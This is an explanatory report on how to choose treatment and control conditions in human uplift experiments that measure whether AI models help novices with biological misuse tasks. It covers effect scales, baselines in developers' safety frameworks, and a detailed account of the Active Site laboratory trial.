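# Choosing treatment and control conditions in AI uplift experiments

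## What an uplift experiment compares

In an uplift experiment, researchers give an AI system to a treatment group, withhold it from a control group, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The task is relevant to misuse, most often in biology, because developers and governments worry that an AI system could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. Uplift is the change in performance that access to the AI system causes, relative to whatever the control group had.

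Companies act on the results of uplift experiments. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that its best models would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons. Anthropic explains the decision in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had Claude. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher.

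Governments also have reasons to want such evidence. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). But an evaluation doesn't have to involve people, and most don't.

### Why test people as well as models

A cheaper alternative to an uplift experiment is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model answers alone, usually with automatic marking. Another option is red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from the model. In a 2024 taxonomy of biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classed both as tests of the model. It classed controlled studies separately because they estimate how much the model helps people compared with existing tools such as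 internet search. Misuse also depends on a person's ability to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

A model's score when working alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what people could do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices are people with little or no practical experience in the field, though each study sets its own cut-off. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with access to several models scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, novices with models scored higher, at 0.278 compared with 0.211 for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak elicitation may be part of the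 reason novices sometimes did worse than the models alone. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or practice.

The gap between benchmark results and laboratory results is even larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half had access to models that did very well on biology benchmarks. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A lack of hands-on skill may explain part of this result, but the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to a review of the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the result for mid-2025 models may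 not hold for later ones.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* similarly concluded that the benchmarks give no strong evidence that LLMs enable amateurs to build bioweapons, mostly because they show so little either way, and that answering the sceptics probably requires physical experiments with people. How closely benchmark scores track laboratory ability is still an open and newly funded research question, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

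### Random assignment

Each participant has two possible results, one with the AI system and one without it, but researchers can observe only one of them. Someone who has worked through a problem with Claude on Monday can't come to it fresh on Tuesday. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing result from other people, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those people resemble the participant.

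Random assignment lets chance alone decide who gets the AI system, so the treatment and control groups match on average in ability, diligence and prior knowledge, and also in traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group can therefore stand in for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the treatment group without the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group might attract more keen and technically confident people, and the effect of their keenness would be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

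Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 participants in a single batch, 76 to the internet and 77 to the internet plus LLMs, and checked that the two groups had similar backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only part of their sample, 47 participants with technical backgrounds, and had another ten alternate between working with and without models on successive tasks. Alternation compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but what a participant learns with a model on one task can carry over into the next task without one.

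Random assignment makes the groups comparable as originally assigned, but people leaving later can undo this. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. When they are counted as failures, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at the cell culture task, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker evidence because access to an LLM might itself influence who keeps attending. Here the two groups lost almost equal numbers (13 and 12), which makes a serious bias less likely. Statisticians call the comparison of full groups "intent-to-treat". It estimates the effect of offering people the AI system, whether or not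 they use it much.

Random assignment also can't correct for the absence of people who never sign up. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a growing number of software developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers most attached to AI were therefore missing from both groups, and the researchers think this lowered their estimate of the speed-up.

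Two further problems remain even with perfectly random assignment. Control participants may use AI anyway, which is called contamination and usually makes the measured difference too small. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them. Hong and colleagues kept the assessors from knowing who had used an LLM, which guards against biased grading but not against the effect of participants' expectations.

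### Uplift as a difference

Write Y₁ for a participant's result with the AI system and Y₀ for the same participant's result without it. Then:

**Uplift = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], for a stated task, kind of participant, working time and amount of training**

E stands for the expected value, which here is the average over the population the experiment is about. The result can be a score, a grade, or success or failure. The conditions after the comma are part of the definition, so changing one of them changes the quantity the experiment estimates.

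Uplift depends on the experiment's conditions, which is easy to confuse with imprecision. In an invented experiment, 10% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group succeed after one day. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/n, or 0.5/√n. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points with 100 people per group, from 5 to 15 with 400, and from 9 to 11 with 10,000. If everyone had a week instead, and 30% of the control group and 33% of the treatment group succeeded, uplift would be 3 points. Both results are correct for their time limits. Adding participants to the one-day experiment gives a more precise estimate of the 10-point uplift, but it can't reveal the uplift after a week.

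Uplift also depends on the task, the participants and their training. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the LLM group did 14 points better on cell culture but about 1 point worse on the three core tasks combined, with the same people in the same laboratory (neither difference was statistically significant in the full groups). As for participants, suppose an AI system raises novices from 2% to 12% and trained biologists from 50% to 54%. A sample with equal numbers of each would show an uplift of 7 points, although novices gained 10 and biologists gained 4. Training matters because people have to learn how to use AI. One of the 16 experimenters interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in somebody who had never used an AI tool, but thought the same person might succeed six months later.

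*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests testing whether a reported result fits into one sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the study period, and the size of the effect with its interval, plus a warning about what lies outside that scope. The laboratory trial's result can be stated this way. Among 153 novices, over 39 four-hour sessions, assignment to mid-2025 LLMs from three developers in addition to web access multiplied the completion rate for the core tasks by 0.79, compared with web access alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Extending that result to other models or other people would take more evidence. The interval includes both a cut of three quarters and a rate more than twice as high, so finding no significant difference here does not show that there was no difference.

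### Three scales for one result

That 0.79 is a ratio, while the definition above is a subtraction. Researchers use three scales, and the same data can look quite different on each. In the invented one-day experiment, success rises from 10% to 20%:

- The difference is 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio, one success rate divided by the other, is 20/10 = 2. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine and just means probability.)
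- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 with the AI system and 10/90 ≈ 0.111 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

Here is the same arithmetic for two results from Hong and colleagues' trial and one from Zhang and colleagues' problem sets.

| Task | Control | With AI | Difference, in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
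| Invented example | 10% | 20% | +10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +31 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when success is rare in both groups. They differ more as success becomes common, and the odds ratio is always further from 1. Reading an odds ratio as "times more likely to succeed" then exaggerates the effect.

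Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but the confidence interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. They also report accuracy of about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, which is roughly 3.4 times as high and still a large effect.

Ratios also don't show the starting rate. Increases from 1% to 2% and from 10% to 20% both double the success rate, but among 1,000 people the first adds 10 successes and the second adds 100. Readers can calculate the effect on all three scales if a report gives both groups' raw success rates.

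### What else people call uplift

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, according to the review of terminology in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute framed uplift studies around what bad actors could do with AI in the real world. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and doesn't define the method. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human performance involved.

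Uplift can also mean the advantage of a newer model over an older one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so this figure can't be meaningfully compared with one from an experiment whose control group had only the internet.

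Another objection to the word "uplift" is that it presumes improvement, but METR's earlier study found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down by 20% in early 2025. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for this reason, and the *Principles and Guidelines* prefer the neutral term "treatment effect". Defining uplift as a difference mostly resolves this objection, because a difference can be zero or negative.

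### Which AI, and compared with what

An uplift experiment also needs to specify which version of the AI system it tests, because developers keep several versions of one model. The public gets the safeguarded model, which has refusal training and any filters active. A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on the new model), Anthropic used the helpful-only version to judge whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, which is useful to know but reveals little about capability.

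A safety classifier is a separate filter that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model and differ only in such safeguards. Turning off a classifier does not remove the model's refusal training, so the "classifiers off" setting in Hong and colleagues' trial is not the same as "helpful-only".

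The control group needs an equally exact description. An internet-only control group may search and read the web but may not use AI tools. A no-resource control group works from its own knowledge. Some analysts prefer a fixed-year baseline, which is a comparison with the tools available in a named past year, regardless of later releases. The choice affects what the experiment can show about marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with existing resources. Uplift is evidence about marginal risk only if the control group had similar resources, and even then it is only part of the calculation.

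Before recruiting anyone, a designer must choose what the control group may use, which version of the model the treatment group gets, how long everyone works, and how much training in AI they receive first.

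## Choosing what the control group may use

A control group always has some technology to work with. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, found that researchers differ widely in what they allow. Some control groups get basic internet search or software without AI, while others can consult human experts or use alternative programs. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so even a programmer without AI had some automated help.

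An invented example shows how far the choice can move the result. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a task with no outside resources, and 10% succeed with the internet. With the internet and an existing AI model that anyone can download, 18% succeed. With the internet and a newly developed model, 24% do. The new model's uplift is then 22, 14 or 6 points, depending on the control:

| What the control group may use | Control | With the new model | Uplift, in points | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
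|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 24% | 22 | 12 | about 33 |
| The internet | 10% | 24% | 14 | 2.4 | about 110 |
| The internet and an existing open model | 18% | 24% | 6 | 1.33 | about 720 |

The last column is the number of people that gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p₀ is the success rate in the control group and p₁ the rate in the treatment group, the number is roughly 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)². (The formula is crude for the top row, where a group of 33 would average less than one success.)

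A designer who picks a stronger control needs a much bigger experiment. Testing the new model against the open one would take about 1,440 people in total. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A study of typical size with this control would probably find no significant difference, even though the new model does help.

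### No resources

A no-resource control is useful for studying how much novices already know, or for checking that a task is hard enough to be worth testing.

A comparison with a no-resource control group is a poor guide to misuse, because anyone planning harm has a search engine. The measured uplift includes everything the search engine would have supplied, which is 8 of the 22 points in the example.

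The problem is partly that the treatment group received two things, the internet and the model. A designer could take the internet away from the treatment group as well. Suppose people with the new model and no internet succeed 20% of the time. The model then adds 18 points without the internet but only 14 with it, because the two sources supply some of the same information. Both figures are real effects of the model, and there is no single correct way to divide the final 24% between the model and the internet.

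A no-resource control can still explain a puzzling result if it is added as an extra group. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight people, Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on know-how may be less of a barrier than many had suggested, but noted that the protocols were fairly basic. A larger study with a no-resource group could show whether people did well because they had the internet or because the tasks were easy.

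### The internet

Anthropic uses internet-only controls because it thinks researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative. This comparison suits a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, or a government that wants to know how much AI in general has changed what novices can do.

The label "internet-only" doesn't specify which paid or restricted resources the control group may use. A university library login gives access to journals that the public would have to pay for. Someone with a budget might buy textbooks or take a course. If the people of concern have these resources and the control group doesn't, the measured uplift will be too large. OpenAI's wording, discussed below, refers to "unlimited access" to older tools, which allows more than a couple of days with a web browser.

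The larger omission is other AI, since someone who can't get the new model may use another chatbot rather than go back to search results. The 14 points in the example are the effect of having this AI compared with having none, and 8 of them were already available from the open model. An experiment that gives the control group only the internet can't separate those 8 points from the 6 that the new model adds.

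### A human expert

Suppose a third group of novices has the internet and an expert on call, and 30% of them succeed. The new model's uplift relative to this group is −6 percentage points. This negative uplift doesn't show that the model is harmless, because novices without an expert still gain 14 points from it.

The comparison serves a different purpose, which is to test whether AI can stand in for previously scarce expertise. Developers use this idea in their definitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, covers a threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark a major change in what people can do, comparable to having continuous access to a world-leading expert. One example of a worrying capability in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is providing information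 similar to what a novice would get from talking directly to specialists.

Giving the control group access to an expert removes most of the obstacles to getting an expert's help outside the study. Experts cost money, work limited hours, and may refuse to help or may report a suspicious request. A model with the same skill could be much more widely available. The result also depends heavily on which expert the researchers hire and for how many hours, so two studies with "expert" controls may use very different baselines.

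Anthropic addresses the same question without putting an expert on call for every control participant. It asks specialists to compare the model with sources and experts of differing quality. This is weaker evidence than a control group because it measures how helpful the model seems to specialists rather than how many novices succeed.

### Existing AI

A developer or regulator deciding about one release will want to know what that release adds to the AI people already have. METR made this kind of comparison between two Claude models, although the task was unrelated to misuse.

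For misuse, a freely downloadable model is the most relevant comparison. Decisions to release such models are often irreversible, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). A company can restrict or retire a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

Downloaded models also provide a more consistent control condition. One experimenter interviewed by Paskov and colleagues reported many more refusals from a public model after an update replaced the version the team had planned around, under the same name. If that happened to the control group's model partway through a study, the control group would do worse and the new model would look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model and running it with the same settings throughout.

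Experimenters have to choose which open model to give the control group, and the choice can be self-serving. If novices reach 24% with the new model, 18% with the strongest open model and 12% with a weaker one, the new model's uplift is 6 points over the strongest and 12 over the weaker one. A developer who wants to show that a release adds little has a reason to pick the strongest, and a critic has a reason to pick the weakest. For measuring marginal risk, the sensible choice is the model a motivated person would find and be able to run, which may not be the one with the best benchmark scores.

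It is harder to decide whether the control group may use a closed model with working safeguards. The model is existing AI, but it may refuse the requests that matter to the experiment. Giving the control group a version without safeguards would overstate what the public already has, and so understate the new model's uplift.

### The origin of the marginal-risk argument

The case for counting existing AI as part of the baseline comes from a debate about open foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that an open model's ability to help with something harmful isn't enough to show that releasing it is dangerous. The paper instead judges a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of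 closed models and existing technologies such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues say an assessor should first identify the threat, then estimate the risk and the strength of defences without open models. The assessor should then give evidence of the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add, explain how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this scheme to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

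The argument is harder to apply once AI is itself one of the existing technologies. In early 2024, a designer could treat "what people could already do" as roughly "what people could do with the internet". By 2026, many other models were already available whenever a new one was released, and designers had to decide whether the control group could use them.

### Moving and fixed baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, the comparison group inside a study, from a baseline, a reference point for judging results across studies or over time. The dispute is mainly about baselines. Some people would compare each model with the AI that exists when the model is released, so the baseline moves, while others prefer a baseline fixed to a particular year.

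The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures only the risk the developer can change. In the invented example, if the developer withholds the new model, people who would have used it turn to the open model and succeed 18% of the time. Withholding therefore prevents 6 successes in every 100 attempts. A fixed baseline puts the figure at 14, which includes 8 successes that would happen whatever the developer did. If the developer keeps a useful model from everyone because of the higher figure, the public loses all the model's benefits and gets less than half of the expected protection.

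Now suppose that the developer's next three models raise the success rate to 30%, 36% and 42%, each adding 6 points to the one before. The risk ratios fall from 1.33 for the first model to 1.25, 1.2 and 1.17, so the releases appear to matter less each time. But the success rate is now 32 points higher than with the internet alone, and 4.2 times as high. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards whenever a release added 10 points would never have had to introduce them.

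One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the fable of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. As open models improve and AI becomes part of everyday tools, the baseline rises and small gains become harder to detect. As the sample sizes above show, an experiment that could easily detect the 32-point total may be far too small to detect any of the 6-point steps. Paskov and colleagues also warn about the opposite mistake of relying on a baseline too old to reflect realistic conditions.

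Another weakness of a moving baseline is that, when several companies use it, each can truthfully report that its model added little to what its rivals had already released. No company is then held responsible for the total uplift that their releases produced together.

People disagree mostly because they use one number for several decisions. Whether to withhold a particular model depends largely on the 6 points. A government considering a measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA should consider the full 14, because screening would work against people using any of the models. Reporting raw success rates for both an internet-only group and an existing-AI group gives readers what they need for either decision.

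A threshold, the capability level at which a developer promises to act, may never be reached if it moves with the state of the art. A fixed reference point is therefore better for deciding whether a model has become dangerous. Later, when the developer decides how much its own safeguards can achieve, it can consider what others have released.

### What developers' frameworks specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, follows roughly this division. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 2021 baseline is from before most people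 had used a chatbot.

OpenAI refers to 2021 again, though only as an example, in one of its criteria for deciding which kinds of risk to track. The criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people can't currently cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. The comparison also covers scale, cost and the kind of person involved, so a harm that a wealthy state could already cause might still be net new if AI let a small group cause it.

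The same document uses a different baseline year for AI that speeds up AI research, comparing the output of OpenAI's researchers with their output in 2024. Those researchers already had AI assistants in 2024, so this threshold covers only acceleration beyond what those assistants provided. The two baselines don't contradict each other, but "uplift" leaves out the contribution of early chatbots here and includes it elsewhere in the framework.

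OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

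These conditions rule out the crudest form of the moving-baseline argument, in which a company drops its protections because another company has none. They don't remove the boiling frog problem, because OpenAI would judge "meaningfully increase" against a world that already contains the rival's model, and a series of adjustments could each pass that test. Being more protective than the least careful developer is also easy if that developer has done very little.

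In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The document keeps the 2021 comparison almost word for word in its description of Tier 2 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

The newer document also has an undated comparison. In Tier 1, a model gives minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", or minor uplift to experts. Search engines in 2026 often include AI answers. Suppose novices reach 18% with such a search engine and 20% with a new model. The model's 2-point advantage over today's search engine fits Tier 1, but its 10-point advantage over the 2021 tools might put it in Tier 2. OpenAI probably means search without AI, and adding a year to Tier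 1 would remove the ambiguity.

The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company would develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as already under way. OpenAI cited stronger cyber capabilities and the need for better monitoring, alignment and security during training, but didn't mention the 2021 comparison.

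Anthropic picked a later year, 2023. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available then, "when AI models were much less capable". Read literally, those tools include 2023 chatbots such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. But the control group in Anthropic's planning trials had basic internet resources and no Claude, which is closer to a baseline with no AI.

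For that kind of task, the mismatch may not matter much. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment of similar design, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with LLMs and those made with only the internet. If 2023 chatbots added little, the 2021 and 2023 baselines are nearly the same for written plans. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that chatbots added little, and they could have helped more with other tasks.

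Naming a year also doesn't settle how much help is too much. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers models that can "significantly help" threat actors. The company concedes that, read very literally, this already includes many models, because they make people more productive in general. It says it will probably revise the wording to match the larger change it has in mind.

In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind applies its Frontier Safety Framework to Gemini 3 Pro. Its threat modelling looks for situations in which the model could plausibly give threat actors meaningful uplift "leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". The word "additional" implies a comparison with a baseline, but the description doesn't give a year for that baseline. Google DeepMind adds that its estimates of expected harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.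 An uplift experiment could supply one part of such an estimate, the change in how often people succeed, and the size of that change would depend on the choice of control.

### Recreating the tools of a past year

A company can write "tools available in 2021" into a policy even if no one has run a control group that used those tools, and running one today is difficult. McCaslin and colleagues discuss giving control participants "2023 level online resources", and point out that parts of the internet had already changed a good deal by 2025. Search engines had begun to include AI, and people were using AI to write web pages, so a control participant could get help from AI without opening a chatbot.

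Filtering search results by date would solve only part of this problem. A filter can hide pages published after 2021, if their dates are right, but it can't restore pages that have since disappeared or the way the search engine ranked results then. Specialist websites and databases have changed too.

The participants have also changed. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies run even six months apart are hard to compare, partly because people become more familiar with LLMs. A novice in 2026 may have learned some biology from a chatbot the year before, and will still have that knowledge during the experiment.

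Researchers could instead reuse results from a control group run in 2021 or 2023. This gives them a control group that used the internet of the intended period, but they lose random assignment. The earlier participants may have differed in ability or pay, and the task and marking would have to be identical. Differences in participants, task or marking could easily account for a gap of a few points between the two groups of novices.

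The usual compromise is to give control participants today's internet but block AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping the control group off certain search engines or websites. Blocking AI removes the biggest difference between 2021 and now, while leaving participants with tools they know how to use. Participants can still be randomly assigned because both groups take part at the same time.

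The approximation is imperfect in ways that push the result in different directions:

- AI-written pages, newer scientific papers and better ordinary software all help the control group. If they raise its success rate from 10% to 12%, the measured uplift is 12 points, and the uplift relative to 2021 is understated by 2.
- Blocking a popular search engine to get rid of its AI answers may also take away good ordinary results. If the control group falls to 8% as a result, the measured uplift is 16 points, which is 2 too many.
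- Against a 2023 baseline there is another source of overstatement, because blocking all AI also takes away the weaker chatbots that people had in 2023.

An internet control group with AI blocked therefore matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline more closely than Anthropic's 2023 one. For the 2023 comparison, a designer could add a group that has the internet and an open model of about the right age and ability. The AI-blocked group approximates either baseline only if its participants don't use AI, which is hard to ensure when they can open a chatbot on their own phones.

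## Running an internet-only control group

The largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory is also a well-documented attempt to keep a control group away from AI. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

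### How the Active Site trial worked

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, so the "novices" were often science students with little practical experience.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment. If only the LLM group had taken it, the course could have caused part of any difference between the groups.

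Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, with micropipetting as a warm-up and RNA quantification as an extension. Together the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

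The control group's internet access had limits:

- **Open:** search engines, YouTube, public databases, online courses and free textbooks.
- **Read-only:** discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and social media. Participants could read old posts but couldn't ask anything.
- **Blocked:** chatbots, AI summaries in search results, chatrooms, messaging apps and email.

Active Site enforced the blocks on both the devices and the network, so a participant who got around one would still face the other. The LLM group had the same internet access plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Active Site supplied both groups with laptops and phones for use only during sessions, and the groups worked in separate spaces. The rules also banned everyone from studying the tasks at home and barred the control group from getting help from AI.

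### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had named this as their main outcome in advance. The results for single tasks mostly lean the other way:

| Task | Control | LLM group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
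| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that uses results from the other tasks to improve the estimates for those with few successes. They estimated that LLM access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded,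 so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the trial's best single estimate of the average effect, and it suggests a modest benefit.

They also divided every task except micropipetting into steps, 22 in all. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet-only group reached the step. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that people with LLMs tended to get further. The evidence for faster progress is therefore moderate, and much weaker than the count of steps suggests.

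LLMs also seem to have saved time on cell culture. The LLM group took 33 days on average and the control group took 39 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1 to 11 days), counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure in the other tasks.

### How participants used the models

People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, and total use ranged up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

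About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. This figure covers only the OpenAI and Google models, because Claude's data exports didn't include files. Anyone who uploaded images only to Claude would be counted as never uploading one, so the true share could be lower.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. The control group therefore had a strong alternative to AI, at least for techniques that people learn by watching. A later review of the transcripts also found that the models gave a lot of wrong advice.

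Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. This is a problem for long studies, because the control group may grow more tempted to break the rules and use an LLM.

### What a trial of this size could detect

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Fewer participants succeeded than planned, and the researchers calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

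Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the control group's.

The trial was nevertheless large enough to contradict experts' expectations. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast success rates of 12% for the control group and 27% for the LLM group, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a 15-point gain fits the data poorly. But the forecast implies a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 LLMs didn't add many successes among people like these in eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether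 LLMs doubled a small chance of success.

Hong and colleagues list other limits. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. They chose which tasks to spend time on, and some tasks opened late or only after success at another, so the result for any one task partly reflects how people divided their time. The treatment also changed during the trial, because GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

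### How a control group stops being AI-free

Control participants in an uplift experiment may have access to a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the placebo group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. One experimenter told Paskov and colleagues that this makes cheating a much bigger concern in LLM studies, especially with an internet-only control.

The most obvious way for control participants to get AI help is to use it at home. McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may use commercial tools "after hours" to help with the study's tasks. In the Active Site trial, control participants spent at least 20 hours a day away from the laboratory's firewall, and had just taken a course on getting good answers from an LLM.

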